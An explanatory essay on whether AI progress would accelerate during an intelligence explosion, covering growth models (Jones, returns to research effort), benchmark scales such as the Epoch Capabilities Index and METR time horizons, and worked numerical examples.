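# Whether AI Progress Would Accelerate During an Intelligence Explosion, and How It Depends on Compute and Automated Research Labour

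## What would it mean for AI progress to be superlinear in time?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of rapid, accelerating progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems that do AI research. The term comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) describes a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Because designing machines is one such task, this machine could design a better machine than people could. The better machine could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

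The argument gives the order of these machines but not their timing. Each might take a decade or an afternoon to design its successor, and the successor might be much better or only slightly better. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as a numbered series of systems, each significantly more intelligent than its creator. He identified its most important assumption as the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis may be false. In his example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next system, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series is better than the last, as Good said, but the series levels off about 21% above its starting point.

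Chalmers used the term "speed explosion" for a separate idea about calendar time. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that they are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers credited the argument to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and took this version of it from Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996. He pointed out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, and that physical limits would cut both short. The actual speed of progress would depend on which inputs AI research uses and what returns it gets from them.

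### The inputs and outputs of AI research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates several inputs that people loosely call "compute" and "talent". Research labour is the thinking and engineering in AI research, whether people or AI systems do it. Training compute is the computation used to train a model. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, and inference compute is used to run models after training, including any that work as researchers. Data is a further input. These distinctions matter because the amounts differ so much. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that experiments used the rest.

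Research turns these inputs into better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency, written *A*, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so it doubles when the required compute halves. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a developer who uses ten times the compute on algorithms three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. Capability, meaning what the finished model can do, rises with effective compute.

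In the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion, more capable models supply more or better research labour, which raises algorithmic efficiency, which raises the capability of the next models. Economists describe the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. If 1% more experimental compute makes algorithms improve 0.4% faster, the elasticity is 0.4. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how these elasticities combine.

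### Three scales for the same progress

A quantity is superlinear in time if it rises by more in each equal period than in the one before. AI progress has no natural unit, so the same series of models can be superlinear on one scale and not on another. Researchers commonly measure it by effective compute, time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The time horizon is a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task that a model completes at a chosen success rate, usually 50%, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. To estimate it, METR times people on a set of tasks, runs models on the same tasks and finds the task length at which a model's success rate falls to the chosen level. A model with a one-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

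The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standardised tests for models) into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assume that

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

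where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope governs how quickly scores rise as capability passes that point. Ho and colleagues then searched for the values of *C*, *D* and *α* that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models need never have taken the same test, so long as other models and benchmarks link them.

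The scores do not determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Epoch AI sets both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations that relies on the index. This choice can shift or stretch a graph of progress but cannot turn a straight line into a curve. The shape depends on the assumption of a logistic function, under which the same increase in capability always multiplies the odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark by the same factor. This makes the index behave much like a logarithm.

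Ho and colleagues put no information about dates or compute into the fit. Even so, the capability of the best models came out roughly as a straight line against time, and models' capability as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues, using Epoch AI's data, put the slope of the compute relationship at about 6.5 ECI points per unit of natural logarithm. If gains in algorithmic efficiency count the same as gains in training compute, then

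ECI = constant + 6.5 × ln(effective compute).

Each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points, and each tenfold increase adds about 15. These conversions are rough. Ho and colleagues estimated the corresponding slope within three families of Meta's Llama models and got values from 0.12 to 0.20 on their own scale.

Time horizons fit the same pattern. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of a model's time horizon well (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit). The frontier score rises steadily by 0.55 units a year, which on their mapping multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 annually, doubling it roughly every four months.

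Suppose effective compute grows tenfold every year. Effective compute and the time horizon then grow exponentially, while the ECI rises linearly, by 15 points a year. All three describe the same progress on different scales.

"Superlinear" is therefore a weak claim about effective compute or time horizons, because any exponential is superlinear and steadily growing budgets can produce one without any help from automated researchers. It is a strong claim about the ECI. By the formula above, the number of ECI points added per year is 6.5 times the growth rate of effective compute, so the ECI can rise superlinearly only if effective compute grows faster than exponentially. This holds as long as the ECI is linear in the logarithm of effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues judge that the relation has stayed close to linear across many orders of magnitude of training compute.

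The table gives invented figures for effective compute under four kinds of growth. All start at 1 and roughly double in the first year. The numbers in brackets are the ECI points gained during each year.

| Growth of effective compute | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 2 (+4.5) | 3 (+2.6) | 4 (+1.9) | 5 (+1.4) | 6 (+1.2) |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 (+4.5) | 4 (+4.5) | 8 (+4.5) | 16 (+4.5) | 32 (+4.5) |
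| Faster than exponential | 1 | 2 (+4.5) | 8 (+9) | 64 (+13.5) | 1,024 (+18) | 32,768 (+22.5) |
| Hyperbolic | 1 | 2.0 (+4.3) | 4.6 (+5.6) | 15.6 (+7.9) | 125 (+13.5) | infinite |

Hyperbolic growth also outpaces any exponential, but it reaches infinity at a finite date. The hyperbolic row above follows the formula (5/(5 − *t*))³, with *t* in years. Yudkowsky's shrinking intervals of two years, one year and six months are another example. After four years the hyperbolic row is still well behind the row before it, so a few years of figures are little help in judging whether a curve will reach infinity at a finite date. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Chalmers used the phrase more loosely, for Good's chain of improving machines, whether or not it reaches infinity in finite time. Since no physical process reaches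 infinity, a real event could satisfy only the looser sense.

### One increase in slope, or a slope that keeps rising

A graph of ECI scores can steepen in two ways. A new training technique might raise the rate of progress from 8 points a year to 15 and leave it there. Or the rate might keep rising, from 8 points one year to 11, 15 and 21 in the next three. An intelligence explosion would produce a continuing rise rather than a single increase, because each gain in capability would speed up the search for the next.

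With few data points, a one-time increase in the pace of progress is hard to distinguish from a continuing acceleration, and the choice of statistical test can determine which one is found. Ho and colleagues looked for acceleration by fitting two straight lines that meet at a single breakpoint, whose date is also estimated from the data. In the historical data, the break fell in April 2024, and progress was 1.95 times as fast afterwards. They connect the faster pace with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But a fit with one breakpoint can show only one change of slope, even if the underlying curve steepens a little every month. The procedure also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in artificial data that had none. An observer needs slopes from at least three successive periods to distinguish a one-time increase from a continuing acceleration.

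A faster pace can also be temporary. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, described horizons that had doubled every seven months and then, from 2024, about every three and a half. Its author expected a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of compute and companies could no longer scale it up so cheaply. Two years at the faster pace would make horizons about ten times as long as the old trend implied, and that gain would remain after the pace slowed.

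Even a slope that rises for years may not be caused by AI doing research, because companies might be hiring people and buying chips at an increasing rate. Cunningham and colleagues' definition of self-sustaining acceleration excludes this case by requiring the growth rate to keep rising while human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. No AI company will ever hold those inputs fixed to test this, so anyone applying the definition has to estimate how much of the observed growth comes from the extra people and chips, then check whether the rest is still speeding up.

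### How the choice of scale can create or hide acceleration

Chalmers noted that if Good's argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore accepted only measures that agree reasonably well with intuitive judgements of intelligence. That rules out perverse scales, but it does not settle whether to use effective compute or the ECI, both of which have a sensible use. Effective compute suits questions about the research process, since elasticities concern proportional changes. The ECI is closer to what models can do on tests, though a point on it has no direct practical meaning.

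Single benchmarks distort the apparent trend much more. If a model line's capability rose steadily by 1.5 units of log-odds a year on some test, its five annual releases could score about 5%, 18%, 50%, 82% and 95%. Progress would appear to take off in the second year and stall in the fourth, but only because log-odds translate into percentage scores along an S-shaped curve.

The success rate used to define a time horizon can have a similar effect. In the discussion under *METR Time Horizons*, one commenter noted that the 80% horizon seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise sharply as companies scaled reinforcement learning, and then return to its earlier slope after OpenAI's o3. The 50% horizon showed no such clear slowdown, even though it covered the same models and the two horizons had previously moved together. Commenters suggested that noise in the newest 50% estimates could be one explanation,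 and some wanted data from more models before calling it a trend.

Saturation, the point at which models score so well on a test that it no longer separates them, affects every scale, but in different ways. The ECI can keep measuring progress after any one benchmark saturates because it also uses harder ones, but the transition between them is imperfect. Benchmarks contain errors, and if a tenth of a test's answer key is wrong, a model that gets everything right scores about 90%. A fit that assumes perfect models reach 100% will rate that model too low, which hides acceleration at the top of the scale. Ho and colleagues also think that their method overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models have yet scored well. The first model to do well on one may therefore be rated too high until more results arrive, so a spurious burst of progress could appear and later vanish.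 The index's tests also lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a surge in those areas could be mistaken for a general one.

When a model completes nearly every task in the set, its time horizon lies beyond the longest tasks and has to be estimated by extrapolating a curve. METR's Time Horizon 1.1, the update behind the forum post, added longer tasks and dropped flawed ones. This improves the measurement, but part of any change in trend between versions may come from the change in tasks.

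Errors in the capability scale also affect estimates of effective compute. Effective compute combines training compute, which is a physical quantity, with algorithmic efficiency, which researchers usually infer from the capability gains that growth in training compute doesn't explain. Converting capability scores into effective compute also magnifies the errors. If each doubling of effective compute adds 4.5 points to an ECI score, a score that is 9 points too low because of saturated tests understates effective compute by a factor of four.

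### Three meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

Many discussions of this subject use the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which Yudkowsky popularised in the 2000s when he extended Good's argument. People use it to mean different things, which a research note from METR sorts into three groups. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk use it for any feedback in which a model's capabilities help improve models. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to cause faster than exponential growth. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic require full autonomy, meaning that AI systems carry out the whole process of improving themselves.

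The confusion extends well beyond these authors. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" cover very different ambitions, from a model revising its own answer to a model conducting AI research. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traced the vocabulary from Good onwards and found that most of the terms were never used again after they were coined.

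AI progress can meet one of these three definitions without meeting all of them. Almost every technology involves some kind of feedback, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, so feedback in AI is not evidence of acceleration. Full autonomy does not guarantee acceleration either. A laboratory might hand all of its research to AI systems, and the ECI might still rise in a straight line, or flatten, if each new idea were harder to find than the last. The ECI could also rise faster each year at a laboratory where people still chose every research direction, if its models made those people productive enough.

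## When does AI that improves AI keep accelerating, and when does it fizzle?

A feedback loop can die out, settle into steady growth or keep speeding up, depending on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI system's thinking produces a better AI system, and the return is the extra thinking the better system can put into the next round.

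Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with a nuclear reactor, though he noted that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he was not arguing by analogy. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split more atoms. The multiplication factor *k* is the average number of neutrons in the next round for each neutron in this one. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows exponentially. The first human-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the immediately released neutrons alone had given a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both *k* and how long each round takes.

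He then described three positions on AI. In an "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below 1 because each equal gain in performance requires exponentially more computing. For example, if *w* units of thinking bring a return of log₁₀(*w*), then 1,000 units return 3, and reinvesting those 3 units raises the return only to about 3.001. In an "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above 1, and AI gradually raises the growth rate of an economy that was already growing exponentially. In an "intelligence explosion", *k* is well above 1 even for quick reinvestments that don't have to wait for new chip factories, such as an AI system rewriting its own software.

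Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence of high returns. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large cognitive gains did not seem to need exponentially more selection. He called this summary "incredibly oversimplified". Engineers improving systems that already match the best people could also face quite different returns than natural selection did when it acted on early human brains.

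### Hanson's objection and the reply

Yudkowsky attributed the combustion position, roughly, to the economist Robin Hanson, and noted that Hanson had not confirmed it as a fair account. The world economy is already full of intelligent people who make discoveries and reinvest the proceeds, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades. On this view, there is no reason to expect a different pattern when silicon replaces brains. Any single AI system would also be small beside an economy of more than seven billion people, so for some time the rest of the world would contribute far more to AI progress than the system's work on itself. The position still allows for fast change, and in 1998 Hanson forecast that the world economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

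The reply is that people could not use the gains from agriculture, science and computers to buy larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI system could reinvest its gains in its own hardware and algorithms. Growth theory partly supports this. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the economic arguments, finds that standard models in which research drives growth generally become explosive once labour is "accumulable", meaning that an economy can reinvest its output to create more of it.

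Population history is a partial test, because for most of it extra food led to more people. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) lists how long the human population took to double, starting from about 200 million in the year 0: 1,100 years, then 660, 140, 60 and 40. Growth became steadier only recently, when richer societies stopped turning their extra output into larger families. That weakens the inference from recent growth rates, since the feedback from output to labour was largely missing while economists measured them. But population history does not show that AI research would accelerate, because ideas in AI might become harder to find faster than ideas in farming did. Hanson's point about the size of a single system also stands, but it concerns whether one AI system could pull ahead of the world. Progress could still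 accelerate if many systems at many companies shared the work.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses the disagreement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. Once an AI system does most of the work of improving itself, the optimisation power applied to it rises with its intelligence. If optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant and faster than exponentially when recalcitrance falls. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, intelligence grows only linearly.

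A constant *k* above 1, or constant recalcitrance, produces exponential growth, which is a straight line on the ECI. A self-sustaining loop is therefore not enough to make progress accelerate on that scale. Working out how much more is needed takes an equation that separates the effect of extra researchers from the effect of ideas becoming harder to find.

### The Jones growth model

The economist Charles Jones published such an equation in 1995 to explain technological progress in general. Both the philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI:

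d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *A*^φ · *L*^λ

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and d*A*/d*t* is the amount by which it rises per unit of time.
- *L* is research labour.
- *c* is a constant for the general productivity of research.
- λ (lambda) is the elasticity of progress with respect to labour at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate.
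- φ (phi) is the effect of past progress on further progress. If φ is 1, a fixed team improves efficiency by the same percentage every year. If φ is 0, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage. If φ is negative, even the absolute amount shrinks as the easy ideas run out.

In Bostrom's terms, *L*^λ is the optimisation power, and recalcitrance is 1/(*c* · *A*^φ).

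Cunningham and colleagues report that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. A fixed number of researchers therefore cannot keep efficiency growing at a constant percentage rate. Past exponential progress needed a growing research effort, and the model gives the exact relation between the two. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, *c* · *A*^(φ − 1) · *L*^λ. This stays constant only if the drag from rising *A* cancels the push from rising *L*, which requires

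(1 − φ) × growth rate of *A* = λ × growth rate of *L*.

Efficiency then grows *r* times as fast as labour, where

*r* = λ / (1 − φ).

This *r*, the returns to research effort, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. (When labour grows exponentially, its cumulative total grows at the same rate, so the two descriptions agree.) Davidson and colleagues count cumulative effort because today's technology depends on all the work done so far, so a company that doubles its staff overnight does not double its technology. If φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, *r* is 1.2, and multiplying cumulative effort by ten multiplies efficiency by about sixteen.

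### When AI supplies the research labour

Suppose now that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Labour is then proportional to efficiency: *L* = *N* · *A*, where *N* depends on the number of chips and stays fixed. Substituting this into the Jones equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *c* · *N*^λ · *A*^(φ + λ).

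Efficiency now appears with the exponent φ + λ, because past progress affects new progress both directly and through the larger workforce. Dividing by *A* again gives the growth rate *g*. If *A* equals 1 at the moment of full automation and *g*₀ is the growth rate at that moment, then

*g* = *g*₀ · *A*^*e*, where *e* = φ + λ − 1.

Whether progress accelerates or fizzles depends on the sign of *e*. If *e* is negative, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises, and progress fizzles. Efficiency never stops increasing in this model, but each percentage gain takes longer than the last, so the ECI curve flattens. If *e* is zero, growth stays exponential and the ECI rises in a straight line. If *e* is positive, each efficiency gain raises the growth rate, so progress keeps accelerating even without extra people or chips.

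The condition *e* > 0 means that λ is greater than 1 − φ, which is the same as *r* > 1 so long as φ is below 1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, so progress accelerates only if the next doubling takes less than twice the cumulative effort. If *r* is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times the effort and therefore longer. If *r* is 1, it takes twice the effort and the same amount of time. If *r* is 2, it takes only 41% more effort and comes sooner. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the same three regimes and adds that progress speeds up only while *r* stays above 1. Davidson and colleagues expect *r* to drop below 1 eventually, as physical limits come closer, so any period of acceleration would be one part of an S-shaped curve.

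Notation differs between these papers. Ord uses the letter *r* for the combined exponent φ + λ, which is not the same as the returns to research effort, although both have a threshold of 1. For example, if φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, the combined exponent is 1.1 and the returns to research effort are 1.2.

The assumption that labour is proportional to efficiency accounts only for more copies of the same researcher, but better algorithms might also make each researcher more intelligent. Ord therefore describes the model as one of a "labour explosion", and as something of a lower bound on what could happen, because AI systems could also choose to work on their own intelligence. But the model also assumes that research needs only labour, so it could be too optimistic if the supply of chips for experiments is fixed.

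### A worked example

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency has been growing threefold a year, and that full automation multiplies its growth rate by five overnight. Expressed as a continuous rate, *g*₀ is then 5 × ln 3, or about 5.5 a year. The growth equation has a simple solution, because *A*^(−*e*) changes at the constant rate −*e* · *g*₀. Since it starts at 1,

*A*(*t*) = (1 − *e* · *g*₀ · *t*)^(−1/*e*).

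If *e* is positive, the bracket reaches zero at *t* = 1/(*e* · *g*₀), and efficiency becomes infinite. If *e* is negative, the bracket grows without limit and efficiency stays finite at all times. (For *e* = 0, the solution is the ordinary exponential with rate *g*₀.)

The table shows total progress since automation, measured in years of progress at the pre-automation pace. One year is a threefold gain. All three rows use φ = 0.5 and differ only in λ.

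| λ | *r* | *e* | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 18 months | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.7 | −0.15 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 15.8 | infinite |

Only the last row diverges, after about 1.8 years. In the top row, research runs at five times the former pace on the first day, then slows to 2.7 times after one year and 1.9 times after two. It returns to the former pace after nearly five years, and by then almost ten years' worth of progress has accumulated.

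On the ECI, a threefold efficiency gain adds about 7 points, so with no growth in training compute, the first year after automation would add about 26, 36 or 52 points in the three cases. All three gains are far larger than the usual 7, but the cases would still be close together after six months.

The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates or fizzles, but *r* alone doesn't determine how quickly. If *r* is 1.2 and researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), *e* is about 0.17 and the same fivefold jump leads to divergence after 1.1 years. If *r* is still 1.2 but λ is 0.3, *e* is 0.05 and divergence takes 3.6 years.

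### How seriously to take the infinity

The infinity in the last row comes from treating feedback as continuous, so that every tiny gain in efficiency speeds up research immediately. Real feedback is delayed because developers have to find an improvement, test it and often train a new model before it speeds up research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and shows that a process with a fixed generation time cannot reach infinity by any finite date, because only finitely many cycles fit into the period and each adds a finite amount.

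The last row of the table changes a good deal if the research workforce can benefit from new algorithms only once every three months. The first year then brings 6.4 years of progress instead of 7.3, and the second brings about 19 more instead of an infinite amount. Growth is still faster than exponential, with each quarter bringing more progress than the one before.

Ord finds that progress truly diverges only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. This happens if each round takes half as long as the last, but not if the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, because the sum of those times grows without limit. The size of the improvements matters surprisingly little. A small fixed gain per round is enough for divergence if the rounds shorten fast enough, while even enormous gains are not enough if they don't.

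Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats training time as an obstacle that AI systems could partly work around, because more efficient algorithms would also shorten training runs. Ord expects this to help only until generation times reach some minimum.

Ord also shows that, even with continuous feedback, growth can outpace every exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. Suppose each AI researcher's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of the total number of AI researchers. The rate of progress then follows *A* · log(*A*) instead of a power of *A*, and efficiency grows as a double exponential, which is finite on every date. The Jones equation with AI labour leaves out such cases, because any faster-than-exponential growth it produces becomes infinite in finite time.

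### A large speed-up without self-sustaining acceleration

The top row of the table shows 3.6 years of progress in one year even though *r* is below 1. A technical note on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, makes the same point with a more detailed model. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion*, a blog commentary on the note, reports that with *r* set to 0.7 and no growth in compute, the model still produced 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation. The near match with the table means little, because the table's fivefold jump is an invented number.

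In the Jones model, a large initial jump in the growth rate doesn't mean that progress will keep accelerating. If automation multiplies research labour by some factor, the growth rate immediately rises by that factor to the power λ. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* defines full automation as AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. If speed and numbers count equally, that is 900 times the labour. Progress then becomes 30 times as fast on the first day if λ is 0.5, and about 5.5 times as fast if λ is 0.25. The jump doesn't depend on φ, so a field in which ideas quickly become harder to find could still have a huge jump at the start, followed by a long decline in the growth rate.

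The jump would also be less abrupt in practice, because AI systems will have automated much of the research before they automate all of it. Part of the speed-up comes early, and those earlier systems will have used up some of the easier ideas. The jump from the last months before full automation would therefore be smaller than the jump from an all-human workforce.

All of this assumes a fixed number of chips. Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, credits the general point to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt and works out what happens below the threshold if compute keeps growing exponentially. In that case the faster pace can last. The automated workforce grows because there are more chips and because the algorithms on each chip improve, so its growth rate is the sum of the two. Efficiency grows *r* times as fast as the workforce:

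growth of efficiency = *r* × (growth of compute + growth of efficiency).

Efficiency therefore grows *r*/(1 − *r*) times as fast as compute. Without the feedback it would grow *r* times as fast, so the feedback multiplies its growth rate by 1/(1 − *r*), which is 3.3 for *r* = 0.7 and 10 for *r* = 0.9. The growth rate settles at this higher level, and the ECI rises in a steeper straight line.

Davidson's quick best guesses for the inputs, which also allow for compute growing faster than companies have been adding researchers, make software progress 3.3 times as fast. If software accounts for half of all AI progress and the other half continues as before, overall progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. The model is simple and its inputs are guesses, but it shows that a doubling of the pace would not by itself be evidence that *r* exceeds 1.

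Doubting that AI research can keep accelerating is therefore not a reason to expect ordinary progress after automation. To justify that expectation, one would have to show that AI systems add little to research labour, or that extra labour adds little to progress.

### The general condition for self-sustaining acceleration

In real AI development, better algorithms lead to more research labour by several routes, but the Jones model includes only one. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that covers any number of routes. They draw each influence of one quantity on another as an arrow and label it with its elasticity. A path is a chain of arrows from the level of algorithmic efficiency to its rate of improvement, and its strength is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% more efficiency gives 2% more capability, and each 1% increase in capability makes algorithms improve 0.3%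 faster, the path's strength is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Acceleration sustains itself when the strengths of all the paths add up to more than 1.

The threshold is 1 because acceleration here means an increase in the growth rate, which is d*A*/d*t* divided by *A*. When *A* rises by 1%, d*A*/d*t* has to rise by more than 1% for the growth rate to increase.

The paper's baseline model has two paths. One is the direct effect of past progress on new progress, with strength φ. The other, called the core feedback loop, runs from efficiency to AI capability and then to new improvements. The Jones model with AI labour is a special case. Its labour rises in proportion to efficiency, so the second path has strength 1 × λ and the condition becomes φ + λ > 1, or *e* > 0.

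The total can stay below 1 even when AI systems do all of the research, as in the top row of the worked example, where it is only 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85. The elasticities depend not just on who does the work but also on how hard the remaining ideas are to find and how well researchers can work in parallel. The total would rise to just over 1 (0.5 + 1.5 × 0.35) if better algorithms made each AI researcher more intelligent as well as cheaper to run, so that 1% more efficiency supplied 1.5% more effective labour. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow requires a total above 1, and he gave no argument for that.

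Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could weaken the loop of AI improving AI. Research has diminishing returns, it needs compute and data as well as labour, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some steps, such as long training runs, take time whoever does the work. The last two can matter even when AI systems do nearly all the research. If people still have to approve each research direction, for example, speeding up the rest of the work helps less and less as approvals come to take up most of the time.

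The elasticities can also change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which an AI system can improve. Suppose that each part initially uses half of the compute. Making the improvable part ten times more efficient cuts total compute by 45%, and even an infinite improvement only halves it. While the improvable part still uses much of the compute, the condition may hold and progress may accelerate. As its share shrinks, further improvements save less compute, so the path weakens and the acceleration ends. They call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. A low ceiling on improvement has the same effect. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% of its potential can improve by at most a factor of two.

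AI efficiency could accelerate without AI capabilities accelerating across the board. The core loop depends only on the abilities that help with AI research, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. These might improve faster and faster, since a program can immediately check whether new code runs more quickly. Abilities that depend on scarce data or slow feedback from the world might still improve at their old pace.

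AI progress can also feed back on itself through the economy. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for chips and data that raise capability further. Cunningham and colleagues extend the condition to include this feedback. Because several stocks now build up at once, the extended condition uses a matrix of elasticities and requires its largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, to exceed 1. The economic loop can be strong enough to meet this condition even when the loop through algorithms is not.

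Davidson and colleagues use a simpler version, in which each loop has its own *r* and the values add up. They estimate a roughly 50% chance that better software would keep progress accelerating even if the number and quality of chips stayed fixed. Adding AI-designed improvements in chip technology raises the estimate to about 75%, and also adding AI and robots that build chip factories raises it to about 90%. These are rough personal judgements from March 2025, and they leave out regulation and other human limits on the pace. The wider loops are more likely to accelerate but take longer to start, because a new chip factory takes years to build, while an AI system can run a better algorithm the day someone finds it.

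## How large have the returns to research effort been?

If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would keep accelerating only if *r* were above 1. Nobody has run such a laboratory, so estimates of *r* come from the record of human research. Cunningham and colleagues show that two growth rates are enough:

*r* = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort.

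Suppose a field's efficiency and its research staff both triple every year. Then *r* is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. If one tripling of efficiency takes 100 researchers, the next takes 300 and the one after that takes 900. The logarithms convert yearly multiples into continuous growth rates, which matters when the multiples differ. If efficiency rose tenfold a year while staff tripled, *r* would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, rather than 10/3.

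The formula works only while both growth rates are steady, because efficiency takes time to respond to a change in effort. Suppose the field above has φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, so that its true *r* is 1, and companies start multiplying their staff by nine every year instead of three. In the Jones model, efficiency then rises 4-fold in the first year, 6.3-fold in the second and 7.8-fold in the third, gradually approaching ninefold growth. Dividing the two growth rates after the first year would give 0.63, although *r* never changed. If the companies stopped hiring instead, efficiency would still rise 2.4-fold in the next year, and the ratio would be infinite because staff growth would be zero.

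Counting cumulative effort instead of current staff reduces the error. In the ninefold case, cumulative effort rises fivefold in the first year, which gives an estimate of 0.86. The remaining error is a particular problem for AI, because AI companies' growth rates have changed and the pace of progress shifted in 2024.

### Other industries

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) is the starting point for most discussions of diminishing returns. It compared the growth of research effort with the growth that effort produced in a range of industries, products and firms, and found that research productivity was falling sharply in every case it examined. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

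*r* for computer chips is very high despite this increase in researchers, so the increase is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it sounds. An 18-fold increase over about 45 years is growth of roughly 6.5% a year. Density doubling every two years is growth of about 35% a year, so *r* is a little over 5. Each doubling takes only about 15% more cumulative effort than the one before. Forethought reports similar figures using the cost of computing power and cumulative research spending, with *r* at about 7 for computer hardware over the long run and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though both may be somewhat too high.

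Ideas get harder to find whenever φ is below 1, but whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly this happens. For chips, it has happened slowly enough to leave *r* far above the threshold for acceleration. Across the economy as a whole, however, output per person has grown more slowly than research effort, which implies an *r* below 1.

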